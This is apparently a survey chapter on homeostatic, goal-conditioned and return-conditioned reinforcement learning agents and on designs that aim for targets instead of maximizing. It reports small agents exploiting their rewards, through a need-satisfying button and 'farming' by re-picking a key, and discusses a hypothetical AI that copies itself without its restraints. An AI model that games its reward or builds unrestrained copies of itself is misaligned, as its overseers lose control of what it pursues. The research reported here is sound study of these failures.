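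The agents moved through small grid worlds from a collection called MiniGrid and saw only a 7 × 7 patch of squares at a time. In DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent received up to 1 point for succeeding, and less if it was slow.

The agents also had a homeostatic reward for three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 in every episode and grew a little at each step, up to 1. The setpoints were zero and the drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door completely satisfied the matching need. These rewards led the agents towards the key and the door.

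In some runs, Metoyer made an otherwise useless action set all three needs to zero. Taking that action on the first step earned the full reward of 0.75.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through small updates. Each run lasted two million steps and had its own seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. PPO often rescales its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without this rescaling. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

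| Task | Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved 71 of 80 seeds without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

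By the end of training, the agents with the button were not pressing it compulsively. In DoorKey they pressed it on 6–27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. With rescaling, they had pressed it more often early on, in one setting on about 71% of steps. Over the last tenth of training, they chose actions almost at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and their episodes ran almost to the time limit. Their needs stayed low, with an average drive of 0.02 to 0.04.

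### Solving the task would have paid more

This result is surprising because solving the task gives more reward than just pressing the button. An agent that never reaches the goal gets only the homeostatic reward, which totals at most 0.75 however often it presses. It could collect the same 0.75 and then go on to the goal. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve, so the reward for reaching the goal is about 0.97, or 0.82 when discounted to the start of the episode at Metoyer's factor of 0.99. If the needs grow by 1/160 a step, they reduce the total by at most about 0.03 on the way. The total is then about 1.5, twice what the agent can get from the button alone.

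Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by computing the shortest solution and replaying it with the homeostatic reward. In the settings with a button, the best plan Metoyer found for each layout pressed the button once or twice, solved the task and earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts.

Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments. They cover only a sample of layouts and assume an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. But the limited view can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the same view solved most seeds when there was no button. One of their policies would presumably still beat the cap in a world with a button, since an agent doesn't have to press it.

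The margin was also smaller when needs grew quickly. Metoyer tested a rate of 1/20 per step only without the button. At that rate, needs rose so much on the way to the goal that the shortest solution earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again relieved one need, and a solution with that detour earned 0.97 even on the worst layout.

Therefore, even if a cap means that an agent gains nothing by neglecting the task, the agent may not learn this. Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that an agent acting at random already presses the button often enough to collect nearly all the homeostatic reward. After that, the agent would mostly learn from this reward when to press, and the frequent small rewards for pressing would mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. In DoorKey, 79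 of the 80 seeds with a button reached the goal at least once, usually early on. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse.

Earlier work had found a similar distraction with an uncapped reward. Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for seeing surprising things, then gave it a television whose channel it could change. The agent learned its task much more slowly, although it sometimes still succeeded.

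### Charging for each press

In DoorKey with rescaling, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the homeostatic reward, with needs growing by 1/160 a step, raised this to 20. Also adding the button, which let agents satisfy the homeostatic reward directly, lowered it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone. Without rescaling, agents with only the task reward solved none of their 20 seeds, so that setting can't show whether adding both the homeostatic reward and the button was worse than adding neither.

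Metoyer then charged the agents for each press.

| Cost per press | Seeds solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

In a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, pressing the button stopped being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy was to press once at the start, but the learning agents kept pressing and failed. At 0.1, they all solved the task, although they took longer to learn it than agents without a button. Metoyer tested no penalties in between. This remedy also requires the designer to know that the button exists and to be able to penalize its use, which may not be possible outside a small experiment.

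### Predictions that failed

Metoyer pre-registered the last four rounds of experiments, recording predictions before each one. For the last three, Metoyer also published a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, so readers can check that the released file matches it. However, Metoyer supplied the dates, and nobody else can verify them. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed.

With a penalty of 0.1, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep pressing and only 3 to solve the task. Metoyer also expected needs that keep growing to speed up learning by creating urgency, but agents whose needs didn't grow learned slightly faster. This suggests that the benefit came from the one-time rewards for the key and the door.

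Several failures involved a different exploit, which Metoyer calls farming. In DoorKey without the button, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. No agent did this when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In replays of agents trained at 1/20, the farmers lost reward overall, with an average return of −0.94, because their needs to explore and to open doors stayed close to their maximum. Metoyer had suspected that agents fell into this habit before they first found the goal, but starting them in the goal's room early in training made no difference. Metoyer also expected 12 of 20 agents to farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, but none did by the end of training.

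These experiments used two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so they can't show how often capped rewards fail in general. Metoyer also didn't change the PPO setting that encourages random behaviour. Since the failed policies were nearly random, a different value might have changed the result.

### Several needs at once

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argue that AI agents should have several homeostatic objectives. Roland Pihlakas makes the case more fully in an essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Each objective has a setpoint, and the agent's score is

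−Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ is the current level of objective i, xᵢ* is its setpoint and wᵢ is its importance. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. If its score were simply the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With squared deviations and equal weights of 1, the first option scores −200 and the second scores 0.

Pihlakas expects that an agent with homeostatic objectives can't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another, and that it has little reason to do more once all of them are close to their setpoints. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to be easier to correct, because it expects people to change its setpoints and so has less reason to plan far ahead or resist new goals.

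Metoyer's farmers show that the first of these benefits is not guaranteed. Their reward used squared penalties for three needs, yet they kept relieving one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. The formula penalized this behaviour, but the agents learned it anyway. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions another design, in which a separate sub-agent learns to meet each need and the sub-agents compete to choose the next action.

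Pihlakas also lists unsolved problems. If one setpoint is out of reach, the agent may put all its effort into reaching it, like the undersized heater that runs at full power. An agent that tries to keep food and water perfectly balanced may spend its time running between them. Because needs recur, an objective that is limited at any one time can still require unlimited resources over time.

A reader of the essay objected that a restrained agent might build an unrestrained one. For example, an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but dislikes effort wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, but it could easily copy its own program without the dislike of effort, and the copy would guard the bin tirelessly. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said homeostasis was necessary for safety but not sufficient. Pihlakas also argued that the copy would still have a downside for a well-designed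 agent, which would count any damage the copy did to its other objectives, though this holds only if those objectives cover the damage.

To test whether agents can learn such objectives, Pihlakas and Pyykkö built nine small grid environments. In one, agents collect as much food as they can. In others, they must keep food, or both food and water, within a range, and they lose points while a level is too high or too low. Another has food that regrows more slowly as it becomes scarce. The agents trained for a million steps with one of three standard algorithms. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. The table shows average points per step in tests, with ranges across three neural network designs.

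| Environment | Random actions | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much food as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 19.9 |
| Food within a range | −90.8 | −91.6 to −90.7 | about −92 | about −92 | 8.2 |
| Food and water within ranges | −181.8 | −184.4 to −182.1 | about −185 | about −185 | 16.1 |
| Food that regrows | 9.0 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 4.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 0.6 |

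DQN's results are the most informative because it matched the hand-written rules at collecting food but did no better than random actions when it had to keep food within a range. PPO and A2C were already poor at collecting food, so their failure on the harder tasks is weak evidence about homeostasis. The language model GPT-4o mini, which Pihlakas and Pyykkö tried only once in each environment, also failed to keep food within its range. The averages don't show whether the agents starved or overate.

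Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's reward, these scores subtract points for every step that a level is out of range, so the penalties don't cancel over time and an early mistake can keep lowering the score. The hand-written rules show that staying within range was possible. But they did badly with food that regrows, where random actions scored highest. An agent moving at random took a while to find its first meal, and by then food had spread across the map.

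## How do agents learn to reach a requested state or a requested return?

Metoyer's agents and those of Pihlakas and Pyykkö had setpoints built into their rewards, so changing a setpoint would have meant retraining them. Some agents instead take the target as an input. A user can give a goal-conditioned policy a desired state, such as ten apples in the basket, or give a return-conditioned policy a desired total reward, such as 10 points. Both kinds of policy learn from records of what earlier actions led to, and both can learn to repeat actions that succeeded only by luck.

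### Learning from missed attempts

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, an untrained agent may go a very long time without receiving it. Suppose the orchard robot's goal is ten apples and it ends the day with seven. Every reward that day was 0, so the rewards give the robot no sign that any of its actions were useful.

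*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solves this by storing the day's record more than once. One copy keeps the goal of ten apples and its rewards of 0. Another changes the goal to seven, which the robot did reach, so the last step now earns a reward of 1. This is legitimate because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the orchard responds, such as whether a branch breaks under a given action. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions taken under another, because a robot with a goal of seven would have behaved differently.

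*GCHR* (2025) describes the general method, in which the new goal can be any state that the run reached later, not only the final one. A day on which the basket fills from empty to seven therefore gives examples for seven different goals.

According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), the method assumes that the reward shows only whether the agent reached the goal, and that the designer can work out from any state which goal it achieves. How the designer defines that goal can matter a great deal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) compared several definitions for a simulated robot arm that moves two cubes. When the new goal was the complete state, the arm never succeeded in tests. It succeeded 9% of the time when the goal covered only the parts of the state relevant to the task, and about 50% when training varied which parts the goal covered. A partial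 goal doesn't constrain the rest of the state, so a robot whose only goal is to reach the basket can succeed even if broken branches are left all over the grass.

### The goal is a target, but the agent still maximizes

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use a common form of the objective. Let T be the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. The agent gets a reward of 1 at that moment and nothing afterwards, so its discounted return is γᵀ, or 0 if it never gets there. The value of a policy is the average:

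V(s, g) = E[γᵀ] = Σ γᵗ · P(T = t)

where the sum runs over every possible arrival time t. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the sum is simply the chance that the agent ever reaches the goal.

The goal is a target, but training selects for the policy with the highest value. Like the robot that keeps recounting its apples, the agent gains from anything that makes success a little more certain, however likely success already is.

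*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the optimal goal-conditioned agent as the one that maximizes the probability of achieving its goal. It also defines a bounded agent, whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible chance is 90%, a chance of 81% is enough. Richens and colleagues use this threshold to describe how competent an agent is. It resembles an aspiration level, but it doesn't give the agent a rule for when to stop improving its chances.

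Because discounting favours quick routes, it can also make the agent take risks to save time. Suppose the robot has to get to the orchard gate. Wading through a stream takes 5 steps, but 20% of the time the current carries the robot away. The path round the stream takes 12 steps and always works.

| Discount factor | Value of the stream | Value of the path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47 | 0.9¹² = 0.28 | Stream |
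| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99⁵ = 0.76 | 0.99¹² = 0.89 | Path |

The goal is the same in both rows, but the discount factor determines whether the robot risks the stream. Designers often choose that factor to help the algorithm learn.

Some designs reward the agent for every step it spends at the goal. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the discounted sum of the agent's probability of being at the goal at each future step. This gives the agent a reason to stay at the goal and to return if something pushes it away, much like a controller with a setpoint. By contrast, nothing after the first arrival counts under Jeon and Lee's objective.

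### What goal-conditioned agents can do

Most reinforcement learning research has used networks with about two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used much deeper networks with a method called contrastive learning. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer together if the goal is a state that came later in the same run, and moves them apart if it comes from a different run. The policy then learns to choose actions that make the state-action list close to the goal's list. The agents learned from their own exploration, without demonstrations.

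The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the agents spent near their goals.

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid goes to a given spot | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |

Performance often jumped when the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there. In one maze, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall, and performance was still improving at 1,024 layers. The objective counts only time near the goal, regardless of how the humanoid gets there. Training the humanoid took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with an hour and a half with 4.

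Depth helped much less in offline learning, where agents learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In two of three offline tests, performance fell sharply as Wang and colleagues increased the depth from 4 layers to 64.

Jeon and Lee made progress on offline learning by changing the order in which the agent learns. If nothing is random, the best possible value is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route, so values along a route multiply. If the big tree is 4 steps from the shed and the gate is 6 steps from the tree, the gate is at most 10 steps from the shed. With γ = 0.9, the best possible value of reaching the gate from the shed is therefore at least 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁶ = 0.9¹⁰.

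Many methods estimate the value of a distant goal from other estimates that are still wrong, and the errors add up. Jeon and Lee repeatedly halve each recorded run, down to single steps. The agent learns the values of single steps first, then of pairs, then of longer stretches. Covering a run of 1,000 steps takes about 10 rounds of combining, whereas a method that works back one step at a time takes about 1,000. A second part of the training joins pieces of different runs to find shorter routes.

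With this method, a simulated humanoid reached its goal in a giant maze 93% of the time, up from 79% for the best earlier methods. When Jeon and Lee reversed the learning order, success fell to 18%. On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, a standard set of goal-reaching tests, the average success rate rose from 55% to 64%. Handling many objects remains difficult. On a task with eight cubes, the new method succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 15% for the best earlier method, which breaks tasks into subgoals. On another OGBench manipulation task, the method in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 5% to 51% for four other methods.

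### Asking for a total reward

In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a model takes the desired reward as an input and predicts an action, whereas ordinary methods predict how much reward an action will bring. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets of recorded behavior with the Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of network as language models.

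To prepare the training data, a program takes each step of each recorded run and adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run. If the rewards were 3, 4, 0 and 3, the totals are 10, 7, 3 and 3. The policy then learns to predict the action recorded at each step from the state and the total for that step. The training does not evaluate whether the action was good.

A user who wants 10 points starts the following loop:

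1. Set the remaining request to 10.
2. The policy takes an action that was typical of recorded agents in this state with 10 points still to come.
3. The agent receives a reward, say 3.
4. Subtract the reward from the remaining request, which is now 7, and return to step 2 with the new number.

The remaining request serves the same purpose as the running total that Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state. When the remaining request reaches zero, the policy does what the recorded agents did when they earned nothing more. If they went back to the shed, so does the robot. It can stop at ten apples without a penalty for an eleventh. But if a lucky reward takes its total to twelve, the remaining request becomes −2. No recorded agent that earned only positive rewards was ever in that position, so the robot has no example to follow.

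*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that researchers generally set the initial requested return above the theoretical maximum. The remaining request then never reaches zero, so it only pushes the agent towards higher returns and doesn't make it stop.

### A safe action and a gamble

The loop can fail badly when rewards depend on chance. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. In 1,000 recorded runs, agents chose each action 500 times, and the gamble gave 10 in 50 of its 500 runs, matching the expected rate.

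| Requested return | Recorded runs with that return | What the policy does | What it gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 gambles | Gambles | 1 |
| 5 | 500 safe actions | Takes the safe action | 5 |
| 10 | 50 gambles | Gambles | 1 |

When the user asks for a return of 10, the policy imitates the 50 runs that earned 10. All of those runs gambled, so the policy gambles every time and earns an average of 1. The 450 gambles that earned nothing don't influence this choice, because they are labeled with a return of 0. A maximizer would take the safe action and get 5.

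Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such training leads to when data is unlimited. If β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took action a in state s, and R is the requested return, Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

For a request of 10, the gamble gets probability (½ × 1/10) / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 0) = 1. More data would only make these frequencies more exact. An action that the recorded agents never took gets a probability of zero under this formula, so in theory the policy never finds a new way to earn reward. A real network may still do something unexpected in an unfamiliar state.

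In this example the user can get the best result by asking for 5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a second problem that no request can solve. Suppose a good action returns 1 nine times in ten, a bad action returns 1 one time in ten, and both otherwise return 0. Suppose also that the recorded agents chose the bad action 90% of the time. In 1,000 runs, each action then produces 90 returns of 1. A policy asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 does even worse, since almost all the returns of 0 came from the bad action.

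The same paper gives three conditions under which the achieved return can't fall far below the request. Some recorded runs must have earned the requested return, the environment must be nearly free of chance, and the remaining request must fall by each reward received. Let α be the share of recorded runs with the requested return, ε the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and H the number of steps. If each reward is between 0 and 1, then

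requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the policy gets at least the return the user asked for. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. In a ten-step task where one step in a thousand goes differently and 1% of the runs earned the requested return, the bound on the shortfall is 10.2. The highest possible return is 10, so the formula guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, so the shortfall will be smaller in many tasks, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in some tasks it is about as large as the bound.

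*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves which requests an agent trained in this way can reliably fulfil. Knowing that a run met the request must not change the probabilities of the chance events in that run. The request for 10 fails this condition because gambles succeed 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time among the runs that earned 10.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did and relabels each run with its group's average return. In the example above, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe action 5. The label 10 would not appear in the data, and an agent asked for 5 would get 5. In larger tasks, one network sorts the runs into groups and another predicts the next state. If knowing the group improves the prediction, the groups contain information about luck, and training changes them to remove it.

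Paster and colleagues tested this on a small gambling task with a safe reward of 1, where the Decision Transformer averaged about zero and ESPER got the full 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won at most about 57% of games, while ESPER won 81%. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help. However, ESPER needs to predict how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is hard to learn. Paster and colleagues tested it only with requests for returns.

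### The same bias in relabelled goals

Their theorem also covers goals, because a run's final state often depends on luck too. Hindsight relabelling can therefore make a risky route look safer than it is.

Suppose the stream is in flood, and the robot tries 100 times to reach the gate by wading. It reaches the gate 10 times and ends up downstream the other 90. Relabelling each run with its final state gives 10 runs with the goal "gate" and 90 with the goal "downstream", all of them successes. An agent that learns only from these relabelled runs sees no failed attempts to reach the gate, so wading appears certain to work.

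*Hindsight Experience Replay* also keeps the original goals, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For the goal "gate", the memory holds 90 failures and 20 successes, because each of the 10 successes appears twice. The apparent chance of success is 18% instead of 10%. With four relabelled copies of every original, it would be 36%.

Researchers could easily miss this problem. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard offline tests involve little or no randomness, so an action sequence that worked once will work again.

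### Requests beyond the recorded returns

A user may also ask for a return that no recorded run earned. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the achieved return can follow the request up to about the best return in the data, then drop sharply for higher requests, so asking for slightly too much may yield much less than asking for a return within the recorded range.

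Sometimes the higher return can be reached only by combining runs. Suppose one robot picked five apples in the morning and none in the afternoon, while another did the reverse, and both were at the same tree at noon with the same fruit left. A method that learns the value of each state can combine the first robot's morning with the second robot's afternoon to get ten. A return-conditioned policy asked for ten has no example to learn from, because both runs total five. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such policies can't combine runs in general, even with unlimited data. They also construct a deterministic task in which learning to make the right first choice takes about 10^(H/2) recorded runs, where H is the number of steps, or ten billion runs for a 20-step task.

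The Decision Transformer also takes its own recent history as input, which causes another problem in long runs. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) found that in a maze task this history gradually became unlike anything in the training data, which could make the policy worse. The proposed remedy identifies which recent stretches of history still look reliable. The policy suggests an action based on each stretch, and a separate network picks the action with the highest estimated value. This method cut the longest unreliable period to about an eighth of its original length, but it makes the final choice by maximizing estimated value.

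Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested how closely the achieved return matches the requested return within the normal range. They requested returns across the whole scale for three simulated walking and running robots, with 30 runs for each request. With HalfCheetah, a running robot, several earlier models behaved almost the same whatever return was requested.

Q-ALIGN DT has an additional network that estimates the value of each action. Training includes raising or lowering the request and checking whether the estimated value of the chosen action moves in the same direction. If it moves the other way, the policy incurs a penalty. The penalty only keeps higher requests from leading to worse actions. The policy still learns what each number means from the recordings.

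The table compares it with the Decision Transformer and with QT and QCS, two models that push the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated values. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Model | Typical gap between requested and achieved score | Average score when aiming high |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
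| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS scored higher than the Decision Transformer but matched the requested returns less closely, because training a policy to maximize value leads it to score well even when the user requests a lower return. Q-ALIGN DT improved on both measures. In HalfCheetah, the reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for effort. With Q-ALIGN DT, the robot ran more slowly when the requested return was lower, so a modest request can make an agent do less.

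Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, the policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. The same trained model can pursue a target or act as a maximizer, depending on the return the user requests.

These robots move with little or no randomness, so the results don't show how well Q-ALIGN DT would follow a request when luck matters. In the choice between the safe action and the gamble, a user could reasonably want an average of 3 points. An agent could achieve this by choosing each action half the time, as in designs for expectation targets. But no recorded run earned 3 points, so a return-conditioned policy has no example of that return.

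## Can an agent be built to hit a target on average without maximizing?

If an agent has the expected reward of each action, it can hit a target that no recorded run hit, such as an average of 3 points, by mixing the safe action with the gamble. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have tried to turn this idea into a general design. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* describes the original plan to produce non-optimizing versions of standard learning algorithms. The SatisfIA project continued the work in the hope that agents with such targets would be less prone to Goodhart's law.

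### Aiming for a fraction of the best

Let Q(s, a) be the average total that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it takes action a. The group's simplest rule uses a fixed fraction λ between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent aims for

min Q + λ · (max Q − min Q)

where the minimum and maximum run over the available actions. With λ = 0 the agent minimizes, and with λ = 1 it maximizes. If no action has exactly the value it is aiming for, it mixes one that is worth more with one that is worth less. For example, with actions worth 4 and 12 and an aim of 10, it takes the better action with probability (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = ¾.

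This rule is easy to add to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q from experience. But the owner can't tell from λ alone how many apples she will get. Suppose the robot first chooses whether to go to the orchard or stay in the shed, and in the orchard chooses between picking 20 apples and picking none. In the orchard, it aims for 20λ apples. In the shed, its two options are therefore worth 0 and 20λ, and it aims a fraction λ of the way between them, which is 20λ². With λ = ½, it brings home 5 apples on average, not 10. Heitzig's group used an example with the same formula. The relationship also looked quadratic in one of their grid worlds, but it differs in other tasks, so the owner has to work through the whole task before choosing λ.

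A fixed λ also causes unnecessary randomness. If the robot can pick either 10 apples or none each morning and each afternoon, it could reach 10 every day by working only in the morning. With λ = ½, it tosses a coin both times and ends up with 0, 10 or 20 apples.

### Subtracting what the agent already has

The alternative is to give the agent a target for the whole episode and update it along the way. The obvious update, which the Decision Transformer also uses, subtracts each reward from the remaining target. This fails if the remainder becomes impossible to reach.

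Suppose the target is 10 apples and the robot starts by shaking a tree. Half the time, 15 apples fall into the basket and the day's picking is over. The remaining target is −5, which the robot can't meet because it can't unpick apples. The other half of the time, one apple falls, the remaining target is 9, and the robot picks 9 more. It ends up with 15 or 10 apples, for an average of 12.5.

Rescaling keeps the target within reach. Before acting, the robot works out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve after the action, and where its target lies between them. Once it sees the result, it sets its new target at the same relative position in the range that is still achievable:

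λ = (target − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min)

new target = V_min + λ · (V_max − V_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the limits for the action, and V_min and V_max are the limits for what can still be collected from the new state. Unlike the fixed fraction, this λ changes from step to step. The average equals the target because each limit for an action is the average, over its possible results, of the reward received plus the corresponding limit for the new state. Aiming 40% of the way up the range for every result therefore gives an average 40% of the way up the action's range.

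In the example, suppose the robot can pick anywhere from 0 to 9 more apples when only one falls. Shaking the tree then leads to an average between ½ × 15 + ½ × 1 = 8 and ½ × 15 + ½ × 10 = 12.5. The target of 10 is four-ninths of the way from 8 to 12.5, so the robot picks 4 of the 9 extra apples when only one falls.

| Update | 15 apples fall | 1 apple falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the reward | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
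| Rescale | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Rescaling meets the target on average, but the robot is now five apples off every day, whereas subtraction would have given exactly ten on half the days. An owner who cares about each day's basket would prefer subtraction, and so would an agent that minimizes the squared deviation from the target. The learning agent that Ávila Pires and colleagues built can handle such a score. It estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, not just their average, and takes the action with the best expected score.

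### Learning the values accurately enough

Heitzig's group tested these rules on small tasks with Q-learning and with DQN, its neural network version. One task was a repeated bandit, in which an agent chooses between levers for a fixed number of rounds and each lever yields a set amount plus noise. The others were grid worlds, one with a boat race and one with an empty room and an exit.

The bandit results were promising. At first the agents overshot every target because they started each episode with the levers that gave the most reward. Later they learned to avoid reward towards the end of an episode, which brought their average down to roughly the target. The agents did worse in the grid worlds. Subtraction gave more stable results than rescaling, although only rescaling has a proof.

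The main difficulty is that an agent with a target needs to know how much its actions are worth, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank them correctly. Suppose two trees yield 8 and 12 apples, but a robot estimates 4 and 6. A maximizing robot still goes to the better tree. A robot that aims to average 10 should visit each tree half the time, but it believes both fall short, so it always goes to the better tree and collects 12.

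Early in training, the agents' estimates were too low in this way. Subtraction lets an agent recover, because once it has collected too much, its remaining target is negative and it stops collecting. Rescaling doesn't allow this correction, because it computes the new target from the estimated ranges without using the reward the agent actually received.

A later version trained the upper and lower limits separately, so users could change the target without retraining the agent. After 100,000 steps in the bandit and the boat race, the agents had settled on their final behaviour but still underestimated its value. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. The empty room remained a problem. The group suspected that the low-scoring policy had learned to sit in a corner while the high-scoring one headed for the exit, so neither had good estimates for the places the other visited,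 but didn't test this.

### Planning with a correct model

The group then set learning aside and assumed that the agent can calculate the values from a correct model of its surroundings. Such an agent can hit any average between the lowest and highest achievable. The crudest method is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize for the whole episode. But if the target were the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature, an agent using this method would cause either an ice age or runaway warming, even though the expected temperature would equal the target.

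The group's planning algorithm chooses actions step by step and rescales the target after each one. In one example, a household robot's task is to buy apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time on two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking yields 3 to 6 apples on average, the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home none.

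If the target is 2.5 apples, the robot could walk to the market on five days out of six, buy one pack each time, and stay at home on the sixth. It could also take the bus every day. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so when the bus arrives in time, the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75 apples. It averages this by buying one pack three times out of four and two packs otherwise. The bus arrives in time on two-thirds of days, so the overall average is again 2.5.

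Both plans meet the target exactly, which leaves the designer free to choose between them on other grounds.

### Several quantities at once

Dima and colleagues extended this method to targets for several quantities, such as the shopper's ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always knows its current state, never returns to an earlier one, and knows the probability of every outcome. Including the time in the state is enough to rule out returns.

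Suppose the orchard owner cares about apples and battery charge. Each policy gives an average for both, and we can plot the two averages as a point. The points for all possible policies form the feasibility set. The robot can mix any two policies by tossing a weighted coin, so this set contains the straight line between any two of its points, which means it is convex. The owner's target is also a convex set, called the aspiration set, and the robot can meet it if the two sets overlap.

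The feasibility set can have a huge number of corners, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it. With two quantities, this shape can be a triangle, which needs only three reference policies.

| Reference policy | Average apples | Average battery units |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shed | 0 | 0 |
| Pick from low branches | 20 | 4 |
| Pick from tall trees | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the owner wants an average of 10 apples for 2 to 4 units of charge. The triangle shows that this is possible. Choosing among the three policies with probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙ gives 10 apples for 3 units on average. With d quantities, the algorithm needs d + 1 reference policies. Dima and colleagues prove that any achievable target can be reached with some set of reference policies, none of which needs randomness or memory.

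The robot doesn't simply mix the reference policies, which would mean staying in the shed on half its days. At each step, it does the following:

1. Choose one candidate action freely, by any rule the designer likes.
2. Choose a further candidate in the direction of each corner of the triangle, as a counterweight.
3. For each candidate, shift a copy of the aspiration set to where that action can meet it, and shrink the copy if it doesn't fit.
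4. Find probabilities for the candidates such that the average of the copies lies inside the original set, and give the free candidate as much probability as possible.
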